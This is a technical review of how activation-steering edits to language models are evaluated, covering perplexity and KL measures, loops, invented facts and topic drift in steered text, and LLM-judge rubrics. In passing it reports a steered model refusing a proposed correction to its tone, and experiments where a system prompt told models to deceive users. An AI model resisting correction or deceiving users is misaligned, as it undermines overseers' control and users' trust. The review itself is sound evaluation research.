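Probabilities can also reveal a change that a single sample misses. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. They then asked it to choose between a new car now and a better car in a year. It chose "the latter option", so the steering seemed to have failed. But the steered model had assigned "latter" and "immediate" a next-token probability of 0.39 each, so another random draw could have produced the opposite answer.

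### Which text should the model predict?

The test text can determine whether perplexity rises or falls. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, describe an earlier experiment in which Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 with a vector made from the word "worst". The vector raised perplexity on positive Yelp reviews and lowered it on negative ones. In a preliminary test, Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a sparse-autoencoder feature for French and scored a random sample of a large training corpus. Loss rose most on a Dutch text and fell most on a French one, and neither change would have appeared in an English-only test set.

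Hao and colleagues ran their main perplexity test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with steering vectors for traits such as honesty, power-seeking and extraversion. Each vector was the average difference in activations between contrasting examples. They argued that web text makes little sense as a test for an instruction-tuned model, and they had no reference answers to their questions, so they had the unsteered model answer them. They then measured how probable those answers were under steering. At a strength of 1, perplexity rose on almost all topics, and they concluded that steering vectors generally harm performance.

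That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the unsteered model wrote the answers, which makes a rise in perplexity almost inevitable. Hao and colleagues note that their measure approximates a KL divergence. With answers from the unsteered model, that divergence is KL(P‖Q), which can't be negative. Given enough randomly sampled answers, any edit that changes their probabilities will raise average log-perplexity, even if it improves the model. The test can therefore show how far an edit moves the model from its usual answers, but not whether the new answers are worse.

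The perplexity test covered only one strength and one model, so it also can't show how the harm depends on strength or model size. Hao and colleagues varied strength from −10 to 10 in tests of behaviour and coherence, and report gibberish beyond that range. They also claim that larger models resist damage better, based on coherence ratings from an LLM judge. Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, suggest the opposite. At a strength of 2, with vectors made from 89 examples, the score rose by 3.7% for the 8B model but fell by 8.4% for the 70B model. The same strength may also be a bigger edit in one model than in the other.

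For chat models, some steering researchers recommend reporting perplexity on high-quality conversations, such as the volunteer-written OpenAssistant collection. They warn that many studies ignore side effects or use measures that understate them. An edit inevitably raises perplexity on answers the model wrote before the edit, but it could lower perplexity on human-written answers by bringing the model closer to the human writers. Some change is still expected, since a model steered away from toxicity, for instance, should assign lower probability to toxic text.

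Pres and colleagues instead took 50 open-ended prompts in chat format and had GPT-4 write two answers to each, one showing the target behaviour and one opposing it. They chose open-ended prompts because success on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to open-ended ones. For example, a model steered with a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) agreed to a change in its tone when it could choose between options A and B, but refused when it had no options to choose from.

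A successful edit should make the matching answers more likely and the opposing ones less likely. Pres and colleagues report the two changes separately, as changes in rescaled log-likelihood. The figures below cover the quarter of answers in each group where the unsteered model showed the target behaviour least.

| Steering target | Change for matching answers | Change for opposing answers |
|---|---|---|
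| Truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The truthfulness edit, which used a different method from the other two, worked as intended. The myopia edit made both kinds of answer less likely. Reporting only the gap between them would have shown a gain of 0.03 and hidden the fall in both. That fall could reflect general damage, or the edit may have moved the model away from GPT-4's style. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4's text to evaluate a Llama model may distort the results.

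### Why a low KL may only mean a weak edit

An edit has to change the model's predictions somewhere, or it will have no effect on the text. Suppose an edit raises the share of 40-token texts that mention weddings from 2% to 90%. Sorting all possible texts into those that mention weddings and those that don't can only lower the KL between the two models, so

KL_seq(Q‖P) ≥ 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.02) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.98) = 3.2 nats

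That is an average of at least 0.08 nats per token on text the edited model writes. No edit with a lower sequence KL could have this effect. These percentages are close to those Turner and colleagues report for the wedding vector at layer 6, where it worked best. At layer 16, the same vector changed log-perplexity on unrelated web sentences by only 0.006 nats per token.

A low KL on neutral text can therefore mean that the edit is well targeted or that it is too weak to do much. To tell which, an evaluator also has to measure the intended effect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) examined whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is also the best one for steering. They compared the effects of steering directions at a fixed KL, because a stronger push could make any direction look more effective.

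Sadeghi and Becker's budget applies to the next-token KL(P‖Q), measured after each of 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences and averaged. They measured KL and the steering effect at six strengths, then interpolated along the square root of KL to estimate the effect at the budget. They used the square root because KL grows roughly with the square of the strength for small edits. The budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and the concept.

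These budgets correspond to a common type of steering vector, the difference between two average activations, at a strength of 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B and 0.01 for Gemma 3 12B. Strength is the length of the edit relative to the activation. At 0.1, Gemma's KL was about 100 times as large, so KL was a better common unit for comparing the models than strength.

In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The two directions had the same KL on neutral text but changed the models' behaviour by different amounts. The table shows the results for questions that each model had originally answered wrongly and inconsistently.

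| Rise in "I don't know" answers, percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for "unknown" | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Sadeghi and Becker state that equal KL on neutral text does not necessarily mean equal disruption on a task. They did not measure KL on the task prompts or on generated continuations. Even if KL on generated text were the same 0.002 nats per token, it would add up to 1 nat over 500 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a loop could then rise by up to 0.71. In their experiment with factual questions, the answers were at most 24 tokens long.

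Turner and colleagues matched vectors by length instead of KL. A random vector as long as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector changed the next-token distribution more than the anger vector did, but the text looked much the same as without steering. When they made the random vector ten times as long, the text changed noticeably but seemed about as coherent as before. They judged coherence by reading the samples themselves, but the results suggest that a higher KL need not mean worse text.

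Duan's near-zero KL values probably reflect a weak edit. For the clean features in GPT-2-small, the change in the logits had an L2 norm of about 3.5, which is a typical change of 0.016 per logit over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. By the earlier variance formula for small edits, the KL would be roughly 0.0001 nats if likely and unlikely tokens change by similar amounts. The result is therefore little evidence of how the same features behave at strengths high enough to change what the model writes. Duan also used a strength of 1 in Pythia-70M, where it moved the logits about ten times as far.

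### Does the edit act where the test looks?

An edit may apply to every token, only to the prompt, or only to what the model generates. Turner and colleagues scored only positions without the vector, so their ratios measure how an edit at the start of a text affects later tokens. Sadeghi and Becker and Duan measured KL at an edited position, the last token of a passage. Neither KL test covers a long answer in which every new token carries the edit and attends to earlier edited tokens.

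An edit restricted to generated tokens may never act on fixed text. Suppose a program switches the edit on only when the model processes tokens one at a time, as it does during generation. Under teacher forcing, the program sends the whole text through in one pass, so the edit stays off. The perplexity ratio is then exactly 1 and the KL exactly 0 at any edit strength, even one that would produce gibberish during generation. To avoid this, the evaluator has to mark part of the fixed text as an answer and apply the edit there, as if the model were generating it.

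When an edit acts on only part of a text, the average KL should cover only that part. For example, if the edit acts only on a 100-token answer that follows a 400-token prompt, an average KL of 0.10 nats over the answer becomes 0.02 nats over the whole text.

Conditional edits raise a similar problem. Sadeghi and Becker also tested an edit that rotates the activation only when it already points far enough in a given direction. The activation met this condition less often on the neutral sentences than on the task text. Such an edit could look mild on neutral text mainly because it was off most of the time.

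### Which tokens, and in which direction?

Computing KL exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. Keeping only the most probable tokens saves memory, but it can leave out the change that matters. In the new-car example from Pres and colleagues, the most likely tokens were as follows.

| Unsteered model | Steered towards myopia |
|---|---|
| option, 0.387 | latter, 0.39 |
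| latter, 0.307 | immediate, 0.39 |
| wait, 0.139 | shorter, 0.10 |
| better, 0.05 | short, 0.06 |

"Immediate" was not among the unsteered model's ten most probable tokens. If an evaluator kept only those ten and rescaled the steered model's probabilities to sum to 1, "latter" would get about 0.9, and the vector would seem to have made the model more patient. Adding a category for all other tokens would reveal the problem, because more than half of the steered model's probability would fall into it.

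If both lists follow the same prefix, the published top-ten probabilities imply a KL(P‖Q) of at least about 1.5 nats and a KL(Q‖P) of at least about 2.2 nats. Most of the second figure comes from "immediate", which the unsteered model would rarely write. A budget based on KL(P‖Q), such as Sadeghi and Becker's, is less sensitive to such words.

KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are nearly equal when every token's probability changes by a small proportion, but they can differ by a large factor even when both are small. In the earlier loop example, both were under 0.02 nats, yet KL(Q‖P) was more than three times KL(P‖Q).

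### What an average hides

An average of 0.02 nats over 500 tokens can describe very different edits.

| Tokens affected | KL at each affected token | Average over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 5 | 2 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 1 | 10 nats | 0.02 nats |

The edit slightly changes every prediction in the first case, while in the second it leaves 495 predictions untouched and greatly changes five. With the myopia vector, one word determines the choice between the two cars, and a KL of 1.5 nats at that word would average only 0.015 nats over a 100-token answer if the other predictions stayed the same.

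Perplexity can hide even more of an edit's effect than average KL, because increases and decreases in token probability can cancel. If an edit makes 250 tokens 1.1 times as probable and divides the probability of another 250 by 1.1, perplexity doesn't change. KL is never negative at any position, so its values can't cancel. The perplexity ratio of 0.994 on text unrelated to weddings could therefore come from tiny changes throughout or from larger changes that offset one another.

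Averaging over documents can also hide rare failures. Turner and colleagues gave every document in a group equal weight and used only groups of more than 1,000 documents. If perplexity tripled on one document in 1,000 and stayed the same on the rest, the group's perplexity ratio would be 1.001.

Their token-level analysis shows that the changes were uneven. For most tokens, the changes roughly followed a normal distribution, but there were more extreme changes than that distribution would predict, especially among tokens that became more likely. These figures average over every occurrence of a token, so a token that became much more likely in one context and less likely in another could appear unchanged.

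## What goes wrong in text sampled from an edited model?

In free generation, strongly steered models repeat the same text over and over, invent facts, write ungrammatical sentences and drift off topic. They may also write far too much, or give nearly the same answer to different prompts. Some of these faults appear at strengths that researchers actually use, and others only at higher strengths.

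### Invented facts and loops in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while the models summarised texts from three datasets: news articles, scientific papers and invented messenger chats. The researchers built steering vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic from contrasting examples, such as a cheerful and a gloomy sentence about the same thing. They added these vectors at strengths from −5 to 5, where a negative strength pushes towards the opposite trait.

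The summaries deteriorated in two stages. In the first, they contained made-up claims that matched the steering target. One news article was about Finnair's flights over Ukraine after the loss of flight MH17. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that people had criticised the airline on social media. At a strength of 1.5 towards positive sentiment, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". At −1.5, it wrote that the crash may have been caused by "the failure of the pilots to fly by the safety of the pilots".

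Human evaluators counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries for each setting.

| Contradictions in 25 summaries | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Steering for readability did less harm. At −1.5, which makes the language more complex, the counts were 7 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. With so few summaries, a difference of two or three could be due to chance, but sentiment steering in either direction raised the count for both models.

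At higher strengths, the models began to repeat words associated with the steering vector. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B away from toxic language, one summary of an article on energy bills included "the people of the lives of the people of the positive". When they steered it strongly toward toxic language, the model wrote a single swear word over and over.

Braun and colleagues measured this repetition with Distinct-2, the number of different bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) divided by the total number of bigrams. The table shows averages over 250 summaries, apparently from steering for readability.

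| Strength | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Most of the fall occurs between strengths of 1 and 2. It is slightly steeper on the positive side, where the model uses simpler language. Simple language uses a smaller vocabulary and repeats more words anyway, so part of the fall on that side may be the intended effect.

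The strength at which steering damaged the text also depended on the vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, quality fell sharply above a strength of 1 for toxicity, but was stable up to about 1.5 for sentiment. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they say suppresses toxic output until the edit is strong enough to ruin the text. But the example about energy bills shows that steering away from toxicity can also ruin the text, and safety training should not counteract that edit. Vector length is another possible cause. The researchers did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so a strength of 1 may be a bigger edit for toxicity than for sentiment.

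### Broken grammar and changes of subject

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B towards fear, towards sadness or away from toxicity. In the emotion experiments, they gave the model the first half of a neutral sentence and let it write up to 128 tokens. Given "Keep in mind this", the unsteered model wrote a programming tutorial. The model steered towards fear described a dark forest and a bear attack, and wrote "But I don still coming back into the forest every day." A classifier gave this passage a 0.98 probability of expressing fear, so it would have passed a test that measured only the steering effect.

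Eshraghi and colleagues calibrated the strength for steering every token, so errors like this can occur at a setting chosen for use. They did not count grammatical errors, so the rate is unknown. The change of subject is less clearly a fault, because the prompt had no clear subject and a programming tutorial is poorly suited to expressing fear.

Steering the grammar of a sentence is a cleaner test, because changing the verb tense shouldn't affect what the sentence is about. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards a past, present or future tense, or towards an aspect such as the progressive ("she is driving"). In one task, the model had to repeat a sentence word for word. Given "He has thought about this", Llama steered towards the past wrote "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but a different meaning.

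To estimate topic shift, the study compared steered with unsteered outputs using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. The average was 0.77 when the model had to change a sentence's tense or aspect, 0.69 when it had to repeat a sentence, and 0.56 when it could write any sentence it liked. The last score may look worse than it is, because a change of topic doesn't make the answer wrong when the prompt allows any sentence.

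The study calls an output degenerate if it has no verb or fails any of four repetition tests. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the repetition rate is the share of n-grams that duplicate another one. An output passes if

- fewer than 25% of its single words are repeats;
- fewer than 30% of its 2-grams are repeats;
- fewer than 20% of its 4-grams are repeats;
- its diversity is above 0.5, where diversity is (1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄) and rₙ is the repetition rate for n-grams.

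The study reports degenerate outputs only as part of a combined score, the share of outputs that reached the target and were not degenerate. When the models generated sentences freely with tense as the target, this share was 94% for Llama and 96% for Qwen, so at most 6% and 4% of the outputs were degenerate. For aspect, the shares were only 66% and 51%, but the remaining outputs include fluent sentences in the wrong aspect.

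These results use the layer and strength with the highest combined score the researchers found. For tense in this task, the best strength was 5 for Llama and 100 for Qwen, whose activations are much larger. Replacing greedy decoding with random sampling did not consistently reduce the number of degenerate outputs.

### The same answer to different prompts

The grammar study also shows that steering can make a model's outputs more alike. Llama received three differently worded requests for a sentence. Without steering, it wrote about a sunset, a sunny day and a company's new policy. Steered towards the present tense, it began all three sentences with "I am a 25-year-old". Two of them also included "who is a student at a university in the United States" and differed only in the words "man" and "woman".

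Each of these sentences would pass as a normal answer by itself, so a reader can see the fault only by reading several together. The reader also needs unsteered outputs for comparison, because two of the three unsteered sentences were about the sun. The example is too small to show how often this happens, and greedy decoding probably made the outputs more alike than random sampling would have.

### Repetition and length in conversations

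In a conversation, earlier answers become part of the prefix for later ones, so repetition can build up over many turns. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's first message) to tell each model to deceive users or to be cold towards upset ones, and used steering to push it back towards honesty or compassion.

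They compared three methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token. The two selective methods first measure ρ, the position of a token's activation along the steering direction, and edit the activation only if ρ is below a threshold m. A classifier trained on good and bad responses supplies the threshold. The "target" method moves the activation to a fixed position among the good responses. The "mirror" method uses

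h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂, if ρ < m

where v̂ is a vector of length 1 in the steering direction. At α = 1, this reflects the activation to the other side of the threshold. An activation just below the threshold hardly moves, and one far below it moves a long way.

An unsteered copy of the model played the user. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 conversations of five turns for honesty and 40 of ten turns for compassion. They used two measures of repetition between turns:

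- Sentence reuse is the share of sentences in an answer that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn, with a similarity above 0.8 between their embeddings.
- Cross-turn 4-gram repetition is the share of an answer's different 4-grams that occurred in any earlier turn.

Both repetition measures tend to rise as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, because there is more earlier text to match. On Llama, uniform steering produced the most repetition for both traits, followed by the target method and then the mirror method. In the honesty conversations, the mirror method produced about as much repetition as an honest, unsteered model.

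Uniform steering also made individual answers more repetitive in the compassion conversations. At a strength of 2, the share of repeated 4-grams within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. It rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. In the honesty conversations, it remained below 5% for all three methods.

The mirror method's advantage may come partly from its weaker effect on the steered trait. At the chosen settings, an LLM judge scored single answers at 71 out of 100 for compassion with the mirror method and 78 with uniform steering. For honesty, the scores were 62 and 75. The target method is better evidence that selective editing helps, because it scored 77 for honesty and its output was still less repetitive than that of uniform steering.

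Under uniform steering towards compassion, Llama's average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so nearly all these answers must have reached it or come close. If those that stopped earlier had averaged 360 tokens, about 96% would have hit the limit. Without the limit, the answers could have been much longer, and a model in a loop may never stop by itself. Answers did not grow like this with honesty steering or on Qwen, so length is not a reliable sign of damage.

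### Why a loop sustains itself

Loops are much older than activation steering. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues attributed them to decoding methods that always search for the most probable text, while Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), attributed them to how models are trained. When Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues penalized models during training for assigning probability to tokens that had already appeared, the models repeated themselves less.

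*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how repetition reinforces itself by giving a model many copies of the same sentence in a row. The model assigned the sentence a higher probability after each copy, until the increase levelled off. The effect was usually stronger for sentences that were more probable at the start. An edit that makes certain words more probable could therefore make them more likely to loop.

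Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe a mechanism that may contribute to repetition loops in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between token positions. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. If the text contains "ferry leaves" and then "ferry" again, an induction head makes "leaves" more likely. This is useful in ordinary text, where names and phrases recur, but in a loop it promotes another copy of the repeated text.

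Steering adds a separate push. The edit favours the same words at every token, whether or not they are already in the text. Suppose that a word has a 1% probability without steering, that the edit multiplies its odds by 20, and that each copy already in the text multiplies its odds by 3. (The odds are the probability of the word divided by the probability of all other words. These multipliers are invented.)

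| Copies already in the text | Next copy, unsteered | Next copy, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 | 3% | 38% |
| 2 | 8% | 65% |
| 3 | 21% | 85% |
| 4 | 45% | 94% |
| 5 | 71% | 98% |

The steered model is 17 times as likely as the unsteered model to write the first copy, but about 1,700 times as likely to write three in a row. Switching the edit off after four copies lowers the probability of a fifth from 94% to 45%. The copies already in the prefix account for that 45%, and continuing to apply the edit adds the other 49 percentage points. After five copies, the unsteered model would probably continue the loop too.

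Eshraghi and colleagues steered at each token with probability p, and varied p while keeping the strength fixed. When they steered Gemma-2 2B away from toxicity, it repeated more 3-grams and 4-grams as p increased. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering only half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. But steering half of the tokens still damaged some texts. For example, one continuation steered towards fear contained the words "something I going to tell me going to be okay".

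The result fits the idea that reapplying the edit causes repetition, but doesn't prove it. A lower p also reduces the total amount of steering, so a weaker edit at every token might have helped just as much. All these runs also used a repetition penalty, a limit on the steered features and a correction to the length of the activations, and repetition was markedly higher without such safeguards.

The timing of the edit matters too. In the grammar study, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while the edit steered it toward the past tense. An edit just before the verb gave "It was snowing", but an edit that continued over the final tokens gave "It was a day". The researchers examined only a few sentences this way. Braun and colleagues tried skipping the edit whenever the activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to summaries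 but also weakened the intended effect.

A researcher could separate the two causes of a loop by giving the steered model's looping text to the unsteered model and checking whether the repetition stops. McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar test, but only with off-topic text, which may be easier for a model to escape than a loop.

### Counters and their blind spots

Simple counts can detect repetition without a human reader or an LLM judge. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The share of unique 4-grams is the same ratio for runs of four words. The table shows both ratios for the ferry loop and two other texts, with punctuation and capitalization ignored.

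| Text | Type-token ratio | Unique 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| "The ferry leaves at noon. The ferry leaves at noon. The ferry leaves at noon." | 5/15 = 0.33 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| "The ferry leaves at noon. The ship departs at midday. The boat sails at twelve." | 11/15 = 0.73 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| "But I don still coming back into the forest every day." | 11/11 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

Both counters detect the loop. The second text states the same thing three times but still gets a perfect score for its share of unique 4-grams, and the ungrammatical sentence gets a perfect score on both counters. Word salad can score better than good prose because good prose has to reuse words such as "the" and "of".

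For the same reason, the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, so only texts of equal length can be compared fairly. The filter in the grammar study rejects any text in which at least 25% of the words are repeats. That limit works for single sentences, but most well-written pages would fail it. The filter would also narrowly reject the second text, because of the words "the" and "at" rather than the repeated message.

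Definitions of repetition also vary. In the ferry loop, seven of the twelve 4-grams duplicate an earlier one, so the repetition rate is 58%. If first occurrences are counted too, the rate is 100%, because all twelve occur more than once. Eshraghi and colleagues define their measure as the fraction of n-grams that recur, which could mean either. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, distinct-2, which measures the variety of bigrams, fell broadly in line with an LLM judge's fluency ratings.

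Changes of subject call for a measure of meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A low similarity between prompt and answer can be a sign of topic drift, but a change near the end of a long answer may barely affect the single vector that represents it. A loop that copies the prompt, like the ferry loop, would score very high. Comparing the answer's sentences with each other would be better for detecting a repeated message, like the one about the ferry, the ship and the boat.

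An evaluator can detect sameness across samples by comparing the embeddings of different answers or by pooling their 4-grams. Each of the two sentences about the 25-year-old student has 13 distinct 4-grams and no repeats. Together they have 26, of which only 17 are distinct, so the share of distinct 4-grams falls from 1.00 for each sentence alone to 0.65 for the pair. Pooling can also mislead, because a set of incoherent answers may share almost no 4-grams and therefore score as diverse.

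None of these counters would flag the summary that praised Finnair, because its sentences are on topic and not especially repetitive. The only way to find the invented praise is to compare the summary with the article.

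## How do LLM judges and human raters catch these faults?

Steering studies generate too many texts for people to read all of them closely, so researchers usually have an LLM judge rate the texts against a written rubric, and people check a sample of the scores. A judge is likely to catch only the faults its rubric covers, and averaging the scores can hide even those.

### From a sample to a score

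Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, steered three models towards 20 traits, such as humour and apathy, and searched for the best layer and strength for each trait. They evaluated each setting in five steps:

1. Sample: the steered model answers 100 questions that played no part in making the steering vector. Decoding is greedy, and each answer stops at 256 tokens at the latest.
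2. Hide the condition: the judge, Google's Gemma 3 12B, receives a question and its answer, but not the layer, the strength or the unsteered answer.
3. Apply the rubric: one prompt asks how strongly the answer shows the trait, and a separate prompt asks how coherent it is. Both scores run from 0 to 100.
4. Parse the score: the judge has to reply with just a number, in a fixed format that a program can read.
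5. Aggregate: the program takes the mean of the trait and coherence scores and averages it over the 100 questions.

The second step can't hide every sign of steering. If an answer about tax law is full of ships and storms, both human raters and LLM judges can detect that someone steered the model towards maritime language.

The order of the judge's output can matter too. The judge prompts in AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), ask for an explanation and then a score. Macocco and colleagues adapted these prompts and found that the scores agreed better with human ratings when the judge gave the score first. This also cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens per text to 10, which adds up over the study's hundreds of thousands of texts.

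### What the rubrics cover

Many steering studies take their rubrics from AxBench or from Persona Vectors, a framework by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) for measuring and steering character traits.

| | AxBench | Persona Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge scores | Concept, instruction following, fluency | Trait, coherence |
| Scale | 0 to 2 for each | 0 to 100 for each |
| Score for a fluent answer that is off topic | Low for instruction following | Low for coherence |

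In Macocco and colleagues' version of the AxBench fluency rubric, 0 means "incomprehensible or repetitive" text, 1 means noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 means almost perfect. The judge sees only the text and must ignore its relevance, so topic drift has no effect on this score. Under a separate prompt, the judge also sees the instruction and decides whether the text is related to it.

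The Persona Vectors coherence prompt, as Robertson and colleagues adapted it, covers both language and relevance. A score of 0 means the answer isn't valid English, 50 means it is confused or rambling, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question. A score of 40 could therefore reflect broken grammar or a change of subject. None of these descriptions mentions repetition, so it is unclear what score a loop of grammatical sentences should get. Robertson and colleagues report a coherence score of about 32 for one output made of repetitive fragments.

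The prompt is also ambiguous about invented facts. It requires an answer to contain no hallucinations to score 100, but also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. When Robertson and colleagues prompted a model to hallucinate, its answers still averaged 86 for coherence. The summary that praised Finnair would probably score well under either rubric, since neither includes checking the text against a source.

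Small wording changes can adapt a rubric to a new task. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used the Persona Vectors prompt on models they steered to answer in other languages. The original prompt required proper English, so they changed it to allow other languages.

### How an average can hide a loop

AxBench combines its three scores with a harmonic mean, according to Heyman and Vandeputte. (Macocco and colleagues call it a geometric mean, which would also be zero if any score were zero.) For concept score c, instruction score i and fluency score f, the harmonic mean is

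H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it counts as 0 if any of the three is 0.

Suppose an edit steers a model towards carrots, and the model responds to the prompt "Tell me about a vegetable." by repeating "Carrots are a vegetable." until it reaches the token limit. The table compares this answer with two others.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
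| Loop about carrots | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good answer about soup vegetables, with one carrot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Good answer about potatoes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The loop's arithmetic mean is two thirds of the maximum. Its harmonic mean is zero, but so is the harmonic mean of the good answer about potatoes, where the edit had no effect. A low harmonic mean is therefore not evidence of damage. Only the separate fluency score distinguishes the loop from the answer about potatoes.

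The same ambiguity affects benchmark averages. Heyman and Vandeputte list an AxBench score of 0.178 for difference-of-averages steering on Gemma-2-2B and 0.731 for prompting. If AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer separately, the lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at most 18% of the steered answers scored above zero. We can't tell from the average how many of the others were broken and how many only lacked the concept.

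Robertson and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the trait and coherence scores, so a perfectly coherent answer with no sign of the trait gets 50, as does complete gibberish with a trait score of 100. They chose this mean to penalise edits that express the trait but make the output degenerate, but the penalty is mild. A setting that scores 95 for the trait and 40 for coherence averages 67.5, while one that scores 60 and 70 averages 65. When they compared different judges, they instead multiplied the two scores and divided by 100, which ranks the second setting higher, at 42 to 38.

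A harmonic mean can be zero only if the scale includes zero. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models towards explaining things by analogy and combined three scores from 1 to 5 with a harmonic mean. Looping output with scores of 5, 5 and 1 would still get 2.14.

The order of averaging also matters. Suppose one answer is a loop that scores 2, 0 and 0 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another is a good answer without the concept that scores 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0. But if the researcher first averages each score over the two answers, all three averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, even though neither answer is useful. The same effect appears in Xu's data for unsteered explanations by Gemma-2-9B, where the average scores are 2.74, 3.96 and 3.93. These have a harmonic mean of 3.44, but Xu reports 3.22, presumably the average of the individual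 answers' harmonic means.

In their tests of personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte compare trait scores at a fixed level of coherence instead of combining the two scores. They find the steering strengths that put coherence just above and just below 80, then interpolate to estimate the trait score at 80. They also do this at the average coherence of answers from a model prompted to show the trait. The choice of coherence level can change the ranking. On Llama-3.2-3B, an edit whose strength varied from token to token had a trait score of 89.6 at a coherence of 80, compared with 79.3 for a constant edit. At the coherence of prompted answers, the constant edit scored higher, 57.4 to 52.6.

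### How well do judges agree with people?

Macocco and colleagues checked their judge, OLMo2-32B, by rating 1,200 texts themselves. They drew the texts at random from the outputs of their concept-injection experiments, which included steered, prompted, fine-tuned and unmodified models. Each author rated a share of the texts with the judge's instructions and without knowing which model or method had produced them. (The counts below add up to 1,188 in each row.)

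| Score | Same rating | 1 point apart | 2 points apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

Linear kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A two-point gap between ratings counts twice as much as a one-point gap. Macocco and colleagues consider values above 0.60 substantial.

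The fluency result is better than its kappa suggests. The judge and the raters differed by a total of 199 points on fluency and 251 on concept, yet fluency has the lower kappa. When most texts get the same rating, two raters will often agree by chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. Based on the published figures, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.44 points for fluency and 0.96 for concept. The most reassuring result for someone looking for damage is that only 15 texts, about 1%, had a two-point gap in fluency, where one side saw broken text and the other saw nearly perfect text.

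The kappa for instruction following is low largely because the human rater gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2 in 176 cases. Most of these texts restated or elaborated on the instruction without properly carrying it out. For example, in response to "Explain a belief", a model wrote "A belief is a deep, personal conviction" and continued with the definition. Under the published rubric, a text that only comments on the instruction or specifies it further gets a 1, so the judge was not applying its own rubric. Some readers might still agree with the judge in this example, since a definition explains what a belief is.

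These 176 cases make up more than half of the one-point gaps. If they counted as agreements, the judge and the raters would match on 993 texts, about as many as for concept, and kappa would be roughly 0.69, assuming the same chance level.

The main weakness of this check is that the researchers did the rating themselves. They didn't know where each text came from, but they knew what steered text tends to look like. The texts were also short, at most 100 tokens, so the check is weak evidence about faults that appear later in a long answer. On 30 further texts that all the raters scored, their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, averaged 0.82 across the different scores.

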